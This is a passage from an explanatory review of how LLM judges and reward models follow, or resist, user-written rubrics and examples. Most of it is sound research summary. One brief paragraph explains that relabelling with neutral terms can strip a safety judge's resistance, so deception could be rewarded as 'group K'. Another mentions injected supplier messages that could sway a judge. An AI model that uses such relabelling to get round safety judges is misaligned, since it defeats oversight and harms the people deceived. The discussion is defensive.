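Every added rule needs its own check. Pan and colleagues tested one on HUMAINE, a set of 30,425 comparisons of AI systems with human scores on four criteria. The rule let each criterion count for anything from 20% to 40%, which settled 756 comparisons that the simple rule had left open. Its verdicts on those contradicted the person's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the simple rule's verdicts. People who can't state such limits can instead pick a winner in a few conflicting pairs, and the program keeps only the weightings that fit their choices. With up to four choices from each MultiPref rater, this method settled 110 more comparisons.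 The rater had a clear preference in 106 of them, and the verdict contradicted it in 16.

### Which end of the scale is good

The numbers attached to the levels can also lead a judge to depart from the rubric. The scale-reversal test by Kim and colleagues, described earlier, covered seven judges on five benchmarks. They measured a deficit, which is how much more often a judge disagrees with its first scores when the scale is reversed than when the ordinary run is repeated. The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and larger than two percentage points in 30. The largest was for Gemma 4 31B on a ten-point scale, where it repeated 95.6% of its scores in a second ordinary run but only 62.3% when the scale was reversed. (Longer scales leave more room to disagree, so this isn't comparable with the results on five-point scales.) Larger models were not necessarily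 less affected, as the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had a larger deficit than the 27-billion version on four of the five benchmarks.

On summaries, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency, which a judge can check against the source text, and their largest on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges do better when they can check a criterion against something external, but they note that judges did badly on safety even though its criteria were fairly explicit. If they are right, a price range should be a more reliable criterion than "friendly".

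One partial remedy is to score everything in both directions and average the results, which doubles the number of scoring runs. Averaging brought the judges closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations, and it raised accuracy in 17 of 21 combinations on the benchmarks that compare two answers. Some of that gain could come from averaging two runs, whatever their direction.

The owner's simplest precaution is to make higher scores better. A judge asked for the distance from $920 would have to treat low numbers as good. A scale from "supplier gets least" to "supplier gets most" may be worse, because the best level would be somewhere in the middle. Kim and colleagues didn't test such scales, but the owner can avoid the problem by defining the top level as a price within the range.

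### Reward models trained to follow written principles

An ordinary reward model can't take a rubric as input, but developers have trained some that can. One of these, RewardAnything, is built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of a text, and set 50 aside for testing. Four larger models ranked answers by how well they followed each of the other 150 principles, and an algorithm combined the parts of the rankings on which most of the four agreed. This produced about 4,000 training examples. In training, the model wrote its reasoning, then scored and ranked the answers. Its reward depended mainly on how well its scores and ranking matched the agreed ones, with larger penalties for putting two answers in the wrong order when they were far apart in quality.

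The 50 remaining principles went into RABench, a benchmark of 1,002 rankings that two people checked. RewardAnything put 81.9% of pairs in the right order, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B before this training and 82.5% for the much larger GPT-4.1. A version that was not given the principles got 67.4%, so including them added about 14 points.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, took their principles from people's written comments on 40,821 pairs of answers. A language model turned the comments into yes-or-no judgments, such as "code readability: no". The researchers kept a principle only when every annotator of the same answer had raised something similar, which cut 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer whether a response satisfies a given principle. The reward is

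r = log P(yes) − log P(no),

so a model that puts 80% on yes and 20% on no gives a reward of 1.39. The model generates only one token per verdict, which takes less than a tenth of a second.

Their benchmark, PrincipleBench, has 487 cases on which three annotators agreed. The new model got 91.6% of them right. However, an ordinary reward model trained on similar data, and given no principle at all, got 89.5%, only about ten cases fewer. RewardAnything got 73.5%, well below the model that saw no principle. (Wang and colleagues also corrected RewardAnything's score on RM-Bench, an older test, from 86.4% to 83.1%, because the original average used the wrong formula.)

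The small gap on PrincipleBench is unsurprising, because almost everyone shares its principles: clarity, accuracy, relevance, lack of repetition, use of the right language, inclusion of key information and meeting the request. The default already favours all of these. The training method also works against atypical users, because the filter discards any principle that only one annotator cared about.

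RABench is more varied, but its published examples are conventional too, such as an encouraging tone or language without jargon. Outside the benchmark, Yu and colleagues tried one odd principle, telling the model to favor only long responses and ignore accuracy. They scored the results against factual correctness, so a model that followed it perfectly would have scored badly. Neither benchmark therefore predicts departure accuracy for someone like the shop owner, let alone for a user whose rubric contradicts what the judge was trained to prefer.

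### Criteria change as people grade

Even a careful owner may not know all the criteria in advance. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine developers who built automatic checks for a system that picked out well-known names in tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of mistake they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. The study calls this criteria drift. One developer twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

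The shop owner might likewise see a $915 deal that requires payment on delivery and realise that the rubric doesn't cover payment terms.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether such revisions are real changes of standard or responses to quirks of the particular outputs being reviewed. An owner can find out by applying the revised rubric to new deals. The question matters more in training, because the policy's behaviour keeps changing. A rubric written after reading early deals may not cover a tactic the policy picks up later, so the owner should review new deals from time to time.

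More recent evidence suggests that most revision happens early. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) gave eight experts in fields such as healthcare and law a tool that compares cases and proposes criteria from the differences. Each expert labelled three to eight cases in 35 to 40 minutes. Five added one or two criteria and five deleted one to three, but the experts rarely returned to the criteria after first inspecting them. The sessions were too short to show whether the experts would have changed their minds a month later.

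The same study suggests that writing rules is worth the effort. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a prompt tuned on one example per score level matched clinicians' ratings of injury severity 46% of the time, while a prompt containing the data set's written rules matched them 78%. The gain was smaller on essays (31% to 41%) and smallest on product searches (54% to 56%). The comparison is biased towards rules, because there were only three to six examples and the rules came with the data sets.

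Writing a rubric may therefore take the owner about an hour, and labelling the test pairs can easily take longer. When Feng and colleagues timed 20 researchers comparing AI answers, each comparison took 7.3 minutes on average, or 10.4 minutes when the answers were close in quality. At the average rate, the 200 pairs in the earlier example would take about 24 hours. An owner who reads only a price and a short summary might need 15 seconds per pair, or 50 minutes for all 200, but judging tone from full transcripts would be much slower.

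Criteria drift can waste some of that time, since a label given under the old criteria may be wrong under the new ones. The owner should therefore grade some deals before writing the rubric (one of the nine developers suggested at least 20) and label the test pairs only once the rubric has stopped changing. If the rubric is revised later, the owner may not have to relabel every pair. For example, if the owner raises the upper limit from $930 to $940, only pairs that include a price between those figures need rechecking.

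## When the rubric contradicts what the judge was trained to prefer

A rubric can determine the outcome of every comparison and still barely change the judge's verdicts. Pan and colleagues studied rubrics that leave conflicts unresolved, where the remedy is to write the missing rule. That remedy may not help when the rubric already contains the rule but the judge was trained to prefer the opposite.

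The best evidence comes from safety, where developers deliberately train models to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones in a particular way. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 judges a written safety policy, asked them whether users' requests were safe, and then changed the policy. The judges, most of which are now old, included GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and three models built specially for safety checks.

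### Understanding the case and applying the policy

Alloula and colleagues divide a verdict into two steps. The judge first works out which risk category a request touches, if any, and how severe it is. The categories are misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. The judge then applies the policy, which turns category and severity into "safe" or "unsafe". In symbols,

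f(x | s) = g(h(x), s),

where x is the request, s is the policy, h is the judge's reading of the request and g is its application of the policy. For example, a neutral remark about the history of discrimination against women belongs under violence and hate, but its severity is low, so the usual policy makes it safe.

Steerability is the flip rate from earlier, applied to policies. When policy s′ replaces policy s for N requests,

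steerability = (1/N) Σ 1{f(xᵢ | s′) ≠ f(xᵢ | s)}.

The term after the sum is 1 if the verdict on request i changed and 0 if it didn't. Human annotators had recorded each request's category and severity, so the researchers could work out the right verdict under any policy and how many verdicts should change.

### Five versions of the policy

Each judge worked under five conditions:

- no definition of safety at all
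- the usual definition, under which only high-severity content is unsafe
- a swapped definition, under which anything about self-harm is safe and anything about sex is unsafe
- a strict definition, under which any mention of a risk category is unsafe, even a request for self-harm resources
- an absurd definition, under which only mentions of ball sports are unsafe.

Removing the usual definition from the prompt changed accuracy by no more than 0.02. The judges had already learned a very similar definition in training, so their agreement with the usual policy is not evidence that they were using the text in the prompt.

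On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average under the swapped and strict definitions, but should have changed more than 15%. Their accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

There are at least three possible explanations. The judges might have misunderstood the requests or the new rules, they might be bad at following odd instructions in general, or their training might have taught them to associate safety with a fixed verdict.

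The ball-sport rule tests the second explanation. The test used 240 generated exchanges about ball sports, other sports and unrelated topics such as black holes. Most judges got over 95% of them right, and they also coped when the rule was reversed to make ball sports safe and other sports unsafe. So most of these judges can follow a strange rule or its opposite when training gave them no preference either way. Two of the three specialised safety judges did much worse.

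The researchers then applied the ball-sport rule to the multilingual requests. None of these mentions sport, so all of them are safe under the rule, including the harmful ones. Most judges marked them all safe, but the Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% wrong. Those judges' default policy overrode the rule even though the two had nothing to do with each other.

The ball-sport rule is also simpler than the swapped and strict definitions, so results on it can't rule out misunderstanding. A closer comparison kept the same categories and rules but asked the judges to sort requests into "1" and "2", without mentioning safety, and steerability more than doubled. If the judges had failed to understand the requests or the rules, renaming the answers shouldn't have helped this much. The most likely cause of much of the failure is therefore the third explanation, a prior attached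 to the word "safe" and the ideas around it.

### More flips, but not always the right ones

Steerability counts changed verdicts whether or not they are correct. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe items and on unsafe ones, gives a less flattering picture of relabelling. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50% on it. On the multilingual requests, the averages were:

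| Definition | Labels "safe" and "unsafe" | Labels "1" and "2" |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Swapped | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Strict | 54.1% | 55.9% |

Relabelling removed all of the loss under the swapped definition but hardly any under the strict one, so the word "unsafe" wasn't the main cause of the loss under the strict definition. One possible cause is that the judge overlooks passing mentions of a topic, which would make it fail under any labels.

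In one case, where the judges also saw a model's reply to each request, relabelling cut balanced accuracy under the strict definition from 68.4% to 49.4%, which is no better than giving the same answer every time. Across the study's three data sets, relabelling helped in eight of ten comparisons under altered definitions, but the median change was only about two points.

Besides changing the labels, the relabelled prompt dropped the word "severity" and gave the right answer for each topic. The original prompt for the swapped definition had asked judges to treat all self-harm content as low severity, an odd instruction. Some of the gain may therefore come from clearer rules. The clearer layout made little difference under the usual definition, but it could matter more when the rules are unfamiliar.

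### Do tastes and goals behave like safety?

Safety is probably close to the worst case. Developers train models to hold firm on self-harm, and I doubt they do the same for the price of packaging. I expect a judge to follow the shop owner's rubric more readily than these judges followed the swapped definition, though tests outside safety support this only indirectly.

Older evidence shows that judges outside safety could also do nearly as well without instructions. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues) compared scores from 2023 and 2024 models with human ratings on 34 criteria. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with people was 0.414 when the prompt asked only about quality, 0.468 when it named the criterion and 0.469 when it included the full rubric. For criteria about the text itself, such as fluency, measuring how predictable the text was to the model, with no instructions,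 did better than prompting (0.51 against 0.44).

Full rubrics helped most on less conventional criteria, such as whether a story is surprising. On one set of stories, they raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.34. This fits the ball-sport result, since a rubric has more effect where the judge's default preferences offer little guidance. Defaults that favour the opposite of what the user wants are harder to change.

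Models' default values can be lopsided too. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, gave 20 models dilemmas such as whether a woman should reveal her brother's affair to his wife. Leaving out the least consistent models, and counting only cases where a model made the same choice under four wordings of the question, they found that models chose truth over loyalty 93% of the time and long-term over short-term benefits 84% of the time. Telling the models which value mattered more changed their choices more effectively than showing them examples. These models are also old, and they were choosing actions rather than scoring someone else's.

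The small judge tested on the reversed medical rubrics described earlier is too weak to show much about whether judges keep to their trained preferences outside safety. It made at most a third of the required flips, but it also often missed changes in the answers themselves. When Bagaria and colleagues kept the rubric and replaced an answer that met it with one that broke it, the judge changed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

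Even in safety, some policy changes work well. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had judges review records of AI agents' actions under a strict policy and then a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. These results probably differ from those of Alloula and colleagues because the lenient policy kept the same risks and only raised the threshold, for instance from any violation to clear and significant ones. But the test checked the direction of the changes, not whether the right verdicts changed, so 71% may be too many.

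If that explanation is right, the shop owner will find it easier to make a judge tolerate a slightly high price than to make it prefer one.

### Rewriting the negotiation prompt

A program can check whether the price falls between $910 and $930, so a judge's default preferences can't affect that check. Suppose the owner also wants the supplier to leave believing it got the better deal. Only a judge that reads the messages can assess this, and the obvious prompt is "Did the assistant get a good deal? A good deal is one the supplier believes it won." That one-sentence definition has to compete with everything the model has learned about good deals.

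The owner can make four changes.

1. Use neutral labels. The new prompt could be "Sort this negotiation into group K or group M. In group K, the supplier's closing messages show that it believes it came out ahead. Group M contains all other negotiations." A program then gives group K the higher reward. Words such as "client", "win" and "success" should go too, because they point back to the usual aim.
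2. Separate description from verdict. One prompt asks only for the facts, such as the final price, any threats and the supplier's closing messages. A program, or a second prompt that sees only those facts, then applies the rubric. The description needs neutral wording as well, because "overpaid by $20" already contains a verdict and "paid $920" doesn't.
3. Choose the judge by its measured steerability.
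4. Test the judge with a reversed rubric before using its verdicts as a reward.

Letters are safer labels than numbers because the scale-reversal tests by Kim and colleagues suggest that judges associate high numbers with quality. Those tests covered graded scales, not two-way labels, so "1" and "2" may be harmless, but letters are just as easy to use. Swapping K and M in half the runs would reveal any preference for one letter.

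Comparing two negotiations may also work better than rating each one. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked several models how strongly texts supported or opposed particular values. Ratings from different models differed on whether a text supported or opposed a value 48% of the time, compared with 29% for scores built from rankings.

Neutral labels also remove the parts of the default that the owner wants. Most people would expect a good deal to involve undamaged boxes and an honest assistant. But Group K includes a deal for damaged boxes, or one the assistant reached by lying, as long as the supplier is pleased. The owner has to add requirements for undamaged boxes and honesty to the rubric or check them separately.

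The second change is an inference from the two-step model, and Alloula and colleagues didn't test it. It should help if the judge understands the negotiation but applies the wrong standard. If the judge misreads the supplier's messages, the split won't fix the mistake but will make it easier to find.

### Choosing and testing the judge

Steerability varies between judges but is fairly stable for each one. In the 13-judge study, judges that were more steerable under the strict definition also tended to be more steerable under the swapped one, with a correlation of 0.55 to 0.65 depending on the data set. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable judges and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. Accuracy under the usual policy didn't predict steerability, so the owner can infer little about a judge's steerability from a high place on an ordinary benchmark.

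Specialised judges need particular care because they may ignore a rubric that differs from the one they were trained on. *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard, a safety model, keeps its fixed list of risks even when the prompt contains another policy. Safety models can also be trained to apply policies that users write. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) did this in *DynaGuard*, and their models were competitive with leading reasoning models of the time on free-form rules.

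For the reversed-rubric test, the owner can use pairs of deals such as $880 against $920. The $920 deal should win under the real rubric, and the $880 deal under one reversed to favour the buyer. In such tests of image judges, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) counts an item as correct only if the judge is right under both policies.

This scoring distinguishes two kinds of failure that have the same average accuracy. A judge that always picks the lower price is right under one rubric and wrong under the other, so it averages 50%, as does a judge that picks at random. But the first judge gets none of the pairs right under both rubrics, while the random one gets about 25%.

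If the judge fails the reversed rubric, two more checks help find the reason. The owner can give it an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the negotiation with more messages, and can swap the two prices while keeping the rubric fixed. If the judge passes both checks, a default preference is probably interfering with the reversed rubric, and neutral labels are worth trying. If it fails them too, it is probably not capable enough, and the owner should replace it.

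### The risk of a judge that is too easy to redirect

Alloula and colleagues warn that a more adaptable judge is also more vulnerable to incorrect or irrelevant information, and some of their results support this. When they gave judges short explanations of new slang in the requests, the average F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, rose by 0.06. They also tried explanations that belonged to other requests. These irrelevant explanations barely affected overall performance, but the judges that changed the most verdicts in response to relevant explanations also tended to change the most in response to irrelevant ones.

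That concerns background facts, however, and a judge's response to facts had no consistent relationship with its response to a new policy. The results from Weng and colleagues also suggest that an owner can have a judge that follows real changes and ignores empty ones. They rewrote policies without changing the meaning, and subtracted the flips that a plain repeat would cause:

| Judge | Verdicts changed by the lenient policy | Extra flips from same-meaning rewrites |
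|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | −0.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 7.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6 points |

The two judges that moved least under the lenient policy were the most affected by rewording alone, though five judges are too few to establish a pattern. Some kinds of rewrite had larger effects than these averages. Restructuring the policy's sentences caused 10.4 points of extra flips for Gemini 3 Flash, and moving its exceptions to the front caused 9.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. The ranking also changed with the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the four smaller judges under one policy and the most affected under another, so the owner needs to run this test on the actual rubric.

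Irrelevant details can also change verdicts. Adding version numbers and notes about a review committee to the policy flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest figure, but it also changed 6.8% of its verdicts when the same test was repeated unchanged. The shop owner can check that the verdict stays the same after adding an irrelevant note to the rubric and, separately, after adding a supplier's message that claims the negotiation belongs in group K.

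Alloula and colleagues suggest that developers may have deliberately made safety judges resistant to changed instructions, and a judge that still flags a dangerous request under a rule about ball sports is arguably working as intended. Neutral labels weaken that protection. A business that wanted its assistant to deceive suppliers could relabel deception as "group K" just as easily as the shop owner relabels generosity. The owner can keep some of the protection by having a second judge, with ordinary labels and no special rubric, check each negotiation for lies and threats, since the owner wants the default verdict on those.

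## Giving the judge examples of the user's choices

To write a rubric, users have to state their standard. Many people can't do this, but they can still pick the better of two deals. Labelled examples make use of that ability, but the judge has to infer the standard from the user's choices. The judge's parameters don't change, so the user can swap the examples at any time. The main risk is that several standards usually fit the same few examples, often including the judge's default standard.

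### Three examples and a short explanation

Kwon and colleagues tried this with GPT-3 in 2023. They used the four-part prompt described earlier (task, goal, outcome and question) but replaced the stated goal with the user's examples. Only the examples had to change from one user to the next.

The first experiment used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Some simulated users wanted to reject any offer below 30% of the money, and others any offer below 60%. Ten labelled offers with no explanations were enough for both GPT-3 and a small neural network to learn such a rule. With only one example, GPT-3 stayed accurate if the example came with a short explanation, but the network did not. Without the explanation, GPT-3's labelling accuracy fell by 31.67 points on average, and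 the accuracy of the policies trained on its verdicts fell by 28.8 points.

One label without an explanation isn't enough to tell the two kinds of user apart, because both would approve of rejecting an offer of 20%. An explanation can show which threshold the user applies.

In a harder task, closer to the shop owner's, two agents divided up books, hats and balls, which each valued differently, and the user wanted one of them to negotiate in a particular style. For example, a "stubborn" agent repeats the same proposal, and a "push-over" ends up with fewer points than its partner. With three examples and a short explanation of each, GPT-3 labelled about 90% of negotiations correctly. A network trained on the same three examples got 50% right and needed hundreds more to catch up. That network started with no knowledge of language, so a modern model would probably need fewer examples.

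Policies trained to be push-overs finished 2.95 points behind their partners on average, so the judge did reward letting the other side come out ahead. But the judge was prompted to assess whether the agent had negotiated in the named style, not whether it had negotiated well, so its default idea of a good deal had little influence on its judgments, much as with the neutral labels "K" and "M" earlier.

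Ten people then tried the method in a pilot study. Each chose a style, picked three negotiations as good or bad examples of it, and briefly explained each choice. The researchers trained one policy with these examples and another with the "yes" and "no" labels swapped. The users rated the first policy 3.72 out of 5 for matching their style and the second 1.56. The direction of the labels clearly mattered, but the users didn't rate a policy trained without examples, so the study doesn't show how much the examples improved on the default.

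### What examples add for real people

A study by He and colleagues, published in July 2026, tested the approach on real people, whose standards were less tidy than the simple rules the simulated users followed. Thirty-two trained annotators made 4,200 judgments about which of two assistant answers was more helpful or, in a separate task, more harmless, with "neutral" as a third option. Each annotator made 100 judgments per task. The researchers drew examples from 40 of these and kept the other 60 for testing. Four judge models, all now old, tried to predict the test judgments after seeing one, two, four or eight examples.

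| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy on harmlessness | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| One | 44.4% | 49.1% |
| Two | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Four | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| Eight | 50.3% | 51.9% |

Most of the gain came from the first four examples. These averages cover four kinds of example, which were labels alone, labels with interface logs (mouse movements, clicks and scrolling), labels with spoken reasons, and labels with both. The best consistent set-up was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and spoken reasons, which raised accuracy by 9.9 points on harmlessness, from 48.2% to 58.1%, and by 5.8 points on helpfulness. But this was one of 64 combinations of model, number of examples and kind of example. After correction for the number of comparisons, only three combinations differed clearly from the same judge without examples on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness.

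Adding reasons to the labels raised average accuracy by 1.6 points on harmlessness, which could be chance, and by 3.6 points on helpfulness, which is probably a real effect. Adding logs lowered accuracy on both tasks. The logs took no extra time to collect, because the software recorded them during the judgment, which took just under a minute. To give reasons, annotators watched a replay of their own session and explained aloud what they had been thinking, which took about five more minutes per item. Eight examples with reasons therefore took an annotator 45 to 50 minutes.

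Some of the improvement did not depend on whose examples the judge saw. Without examples, the judges chose "neutral" on harmlessness about 1% or 2% of the time, while the annotators chose it 44% of the time. Anyone's examples could teach a judge that "neutral" was a real option. To account for this, the control used another person's examples, and an annotator's own examples beat those by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. On harmlessness, the advantage grew from nothing with one example to about 4 points with eight. On helpfulness, it was already 4 points with one example and stayed near that level.

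Those few points are real evidence of personalisation, but the results are weaker on the items that matter most, where the annotator departed from the majority verdict. Annotators did so on 20% to 23% of items, and on those the judges gave the annotator's own label 36% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three labels. (The study defines a departure by what other people chose, not by the judge's default, so these aren't quite the same as the departure items described earlier.) The judges broke with the majority on almost 60% of the items where the annotator had done so, but also on nearly half of the items where the annotator had agreed with it.

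The judges also failed to clearly beat a program that always gave each annotator's most common label. On average, they scored 1.9 points below it on harmlessness and 4.2 points above it on helpfulness, and both differences could be due to chance. The best of the 64 set-ups beat it by 8 or 9 points, but choosing that set-up after seeing the scores exaggerates its lead.

Balancing the examples may have contributed to this failure. Whenever they could, He and colleagues drew half the examples from neutral verdicts and half from clear preferences. An annotator who was neutral 80% of the time therefore looked much like one who was neutral 20% of the time, and the judge couldn't see how often each annotator was neutral, which the simple program relied on. An owner who balances the labels could add a sentence giving the true proportions, though He and colleagues didn't test this.

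Accuracy was also lower for annotators who disagreed more with the others. The correlation was −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness, so accuracy is likely to be lower for users with atypical goals. There was at least one exception, an annotator who had agreed with the unconditioned judges on only 5% to 18% of harmlessness items. Examples raised this to between 40% and 63%. The most likely explanation is that this person called most pairs neutral. Examples can apparently convey an unusual standard if it is simple enough.

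### Reversing the labels in the examples

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published a label-reversal test of two small reward models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. They had trained the models to read four of a simulated user's past comparisons before scoring a new answer. In one data set, one type of user always preferred the more helpful answer and the other type always preferred the more honest one.

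The researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some or all of the four comparisons without changing the text. They kept only swaps where every simulated user consistent with the new labels would prefer the opposite answer, so a model that followed the labels would have changed its verdict every time. But 85.95% of the initially correct verdicts stayed the same.

The examples helped the models fit the training cases. On the helpful-or-honest data, accuracy on those cases was about 49% without examples and 97% to almost 100% with them. But on new cases, the models with examples got only 52% to 53% right, so they had learned little about what the users wanted.

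Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts in the text, such as which questions the user had asked before. For example, a model could memorise which answer goes with a particular set of old questions, without learning anything from the labels. The four comparisons for each training case came from a pool of 100, which allows 3.9 million different sets, so almost every one of the 7,516 training cases could have had its own. Swapping the labels leaves the questions unchanged, so a model using this shortcut would give the same verdict. On new cases it would not recognise the set, so its accuracy would fall to roughly chance.

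A judge that hasn't memorised anything can still take the wrong information from examples. Eight past deals show it what topics come up, how long negotiations last and what prices are normal, but this information is the same whichever deal the owner preferred. If most of the examples ended near $900, the judge might treat $900 as the right price, even if the owner had marked those deals as failures.

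Telling the model to use the labels didn't reliably help. On one data set, the 0.5-billion-parameter model changed its verdict after 6.8% of reversals without the instruction and 9.0% with it. On another, the instruction lowered the rate from 20.8% to 8.2%. The comparisons did contain information the model could learn, since a method that writes them into the model's parameters changed 77.8% of verdicts.

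The low flip rate, however, is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that is right 52% of the time gets many of its correct verdicts by luck, and there is no reason for a lucky verdict to change when the labels do. The low flip rate and the poor accuracy on new cases probably both reflect the same failure to learn.

### Why the three results differ

GPT-3 seemed to follow reversed labels, the judges in the study of real annotators learned a little about each person, and the small reward models learned almost nothing. The studies differ in model size, the difficulty of the standard and whether reasons were given. Because all three differ at once, we can't tell from these results how much each one matters, but there is some separate evidence on each.

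Size clearly helps. In the negotiation task, GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, labelled about 15 points less accurately than GPT-3, with 175 billion. A similar pattern appears in experiments that reverse the labels on film reviews and other texts, so that the examples call positive reviews negative. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that only large models followed such labels, given 16 examples of each class, and *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeats the finding in several families of models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested newer models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Given eight reversed examples, Llama 3.1 8B followed them on about 52% of film reviews, so it neither kept its default nor dropped it. (The study's more dramatic result, that the models overrode their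 defaults exactly 0% of the time, is true by definition. It counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite.)

Whether a model can learn reversed labels doesn't depend only on its size, though. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters learned them when the prompt contained everything needed to answer, so the models didn't have to contradict something they already knew. The negotiating styles also met this condition, because anyone can check from the record whether an agent repeated its proposal. Deciding whether an answer is "harmless" depends much more on what the judge has already learned.

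The choice of labels can make the task harder. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models learned arbitrary labels more slowly than ordinary ones but faster than reversed ones. With reversed labels, accuracy rose above chance but levelled off below the score for ordinary labels, even with as many examples as the prompt could hold. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also found that getting a model to reverse the labels on financial news took many more examples than getting it to adopt a persona. This is another reason for the shop owner to mark the $920 deal "K" and the $870 deal "M", because marking $920 as the better bargain would require the judge to learn a reversed label.

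The examples included explanations in GPT-3's negotiation prompts and in the best results from real annotators, but not in the tests on small reward models. When Kwon and colleagues varied the prompt for the stubborn style, replacing or removing the explanations lowered accuracy from 97% to 79%. Using different negotiations as examples lowered it only to 93%.

No published study appears to have run the same label reversal on a large, current judge. The nearest evidence on larger models comes from Yuan and colleagues, who tried to reverse models' default choices in dilemmas between two values. Stating that the other value mattered more changed 83.1% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices and 71.0% of GPT-4o's. Giving examples that favoured the other value, without reasons, changed at most 44.1% and 40.0%. These figures are similar to departure accuracy because they cover only cases where the default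 was wrong for the stated goal. Both models are old, but the gap is large enough to suggest that size alone doesn't make examples without reasons a good substitute for a rule.

*In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* comes closer in design, because either answer could be right depending on the user's past feedback. Models without special training struggled to use the feedback, and small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found the same advantage for fine-tuning when the labels were reversed. Examples may work better for writing than for judging. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that, for models with at least 3 billion parameters, showing the model examples personalised its writing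 better than guiding it with a reward model.

The owner can run a reversal test on the actual judge in a few minutes by replacing their choices with those a hard bargainer would make on the same deals. This is better than swapping every label, which may produce a goal that no one has, such as wanting the price as far as possible from $920. Any reasons given for the choices need rewriting too, since a reason that contradicts its label would make the result hard to interpret.

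### Four examples that teach the goal and four that don't

The shop owner wants the supplier to get about 60% of the gap between the two sides' limits. For the usual batch, that means a price near $920. Suppose the tone is the same in every deal, and the owner gives the judge these four comparisons:

| Deal A | Deal B | Owner's choice | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| $920 | $980 | A | $980 gives away too much |
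| $990 | $900 | B | $990 leaves us almost nothing |
| $930 | $1,000 | A | $1,000 is our limit |
| $960 | $910 | B | $960 is too generous |

Every label is correct, and the set looks balanced, with A and B each winning twice. But the cheaper deal wins every time. A judge that always prefers a lower price agrees with all four verdicts, and the reasons make that reading more likely still. Now compare this set:

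| Deal A | Deal B | Owner's choice | Reason given | Rule it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $870 | $920 | B | The supplier should come out slightly ahead | Lower is better |
| $920 | $980 | A | $980 gives away too much | Higher is better |
| $925 | $900 | A | An even split isn't quite enough | Closest to an even split |
| $590 (limits $400 and $600) | $520 (same limits) | B | $520 gives the supplier 60% of the gap | Closest to $920 |

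The cheaper deal and the more expensive deal each win twice. Each of the four excluded rules contradicts at least one verdict, and only the owner's goal fits every verdict. The last example comes from a smaller batch to show that the goal is a share of the gap, not a fixed price.

Bayes' rule explains why the first set fails. A verdict that is equally probable under the usual goal and the unusual goal leaves the odds between them unchanged, so a hundred examples like those in the first table would leave the earlier odds at 4 to 1 for the usual goal. In the second table, the choices of $920 over $870 and $925 over $900 both count against the usual goal. If each choice is five times as probable under the unusual goal as under the usual one, the odds fall to 0.16 to 1, which makes the unusual goal 86% likely. The other two examples don't change these odds, but they stop the judge from replacing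 one wrong rule with another.

Picking examples at random often produces a set like the first. If the owner disagrees with the default on one pair in five, four random examples contain no disagreement 41% of the time, and eight contain none 17% of the time. This may be one reason the random examples helped so little in the study of real annotators.

Choosing typical cases doesn't solve the problem either. To build a judge of short stories, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) grouped stories by their human scores and picked representative examples from the groups. These examples should cover the range of verdicts, but the judge's default verdict is already right in most of a user's typical cases.

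A more direct approach is for the owner to label a pool of deals separate from the test pairs, run the unconditioned judge on it, and choose examples from the disagreements. The owner then lists the simple rules that would fit those examples and adds a counterexample to each rule. The examples should also include some cases that the unconditioned judge gets right, or the judge may learn to reverse its usual choices.

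### How many examples, in what order and with what reasons

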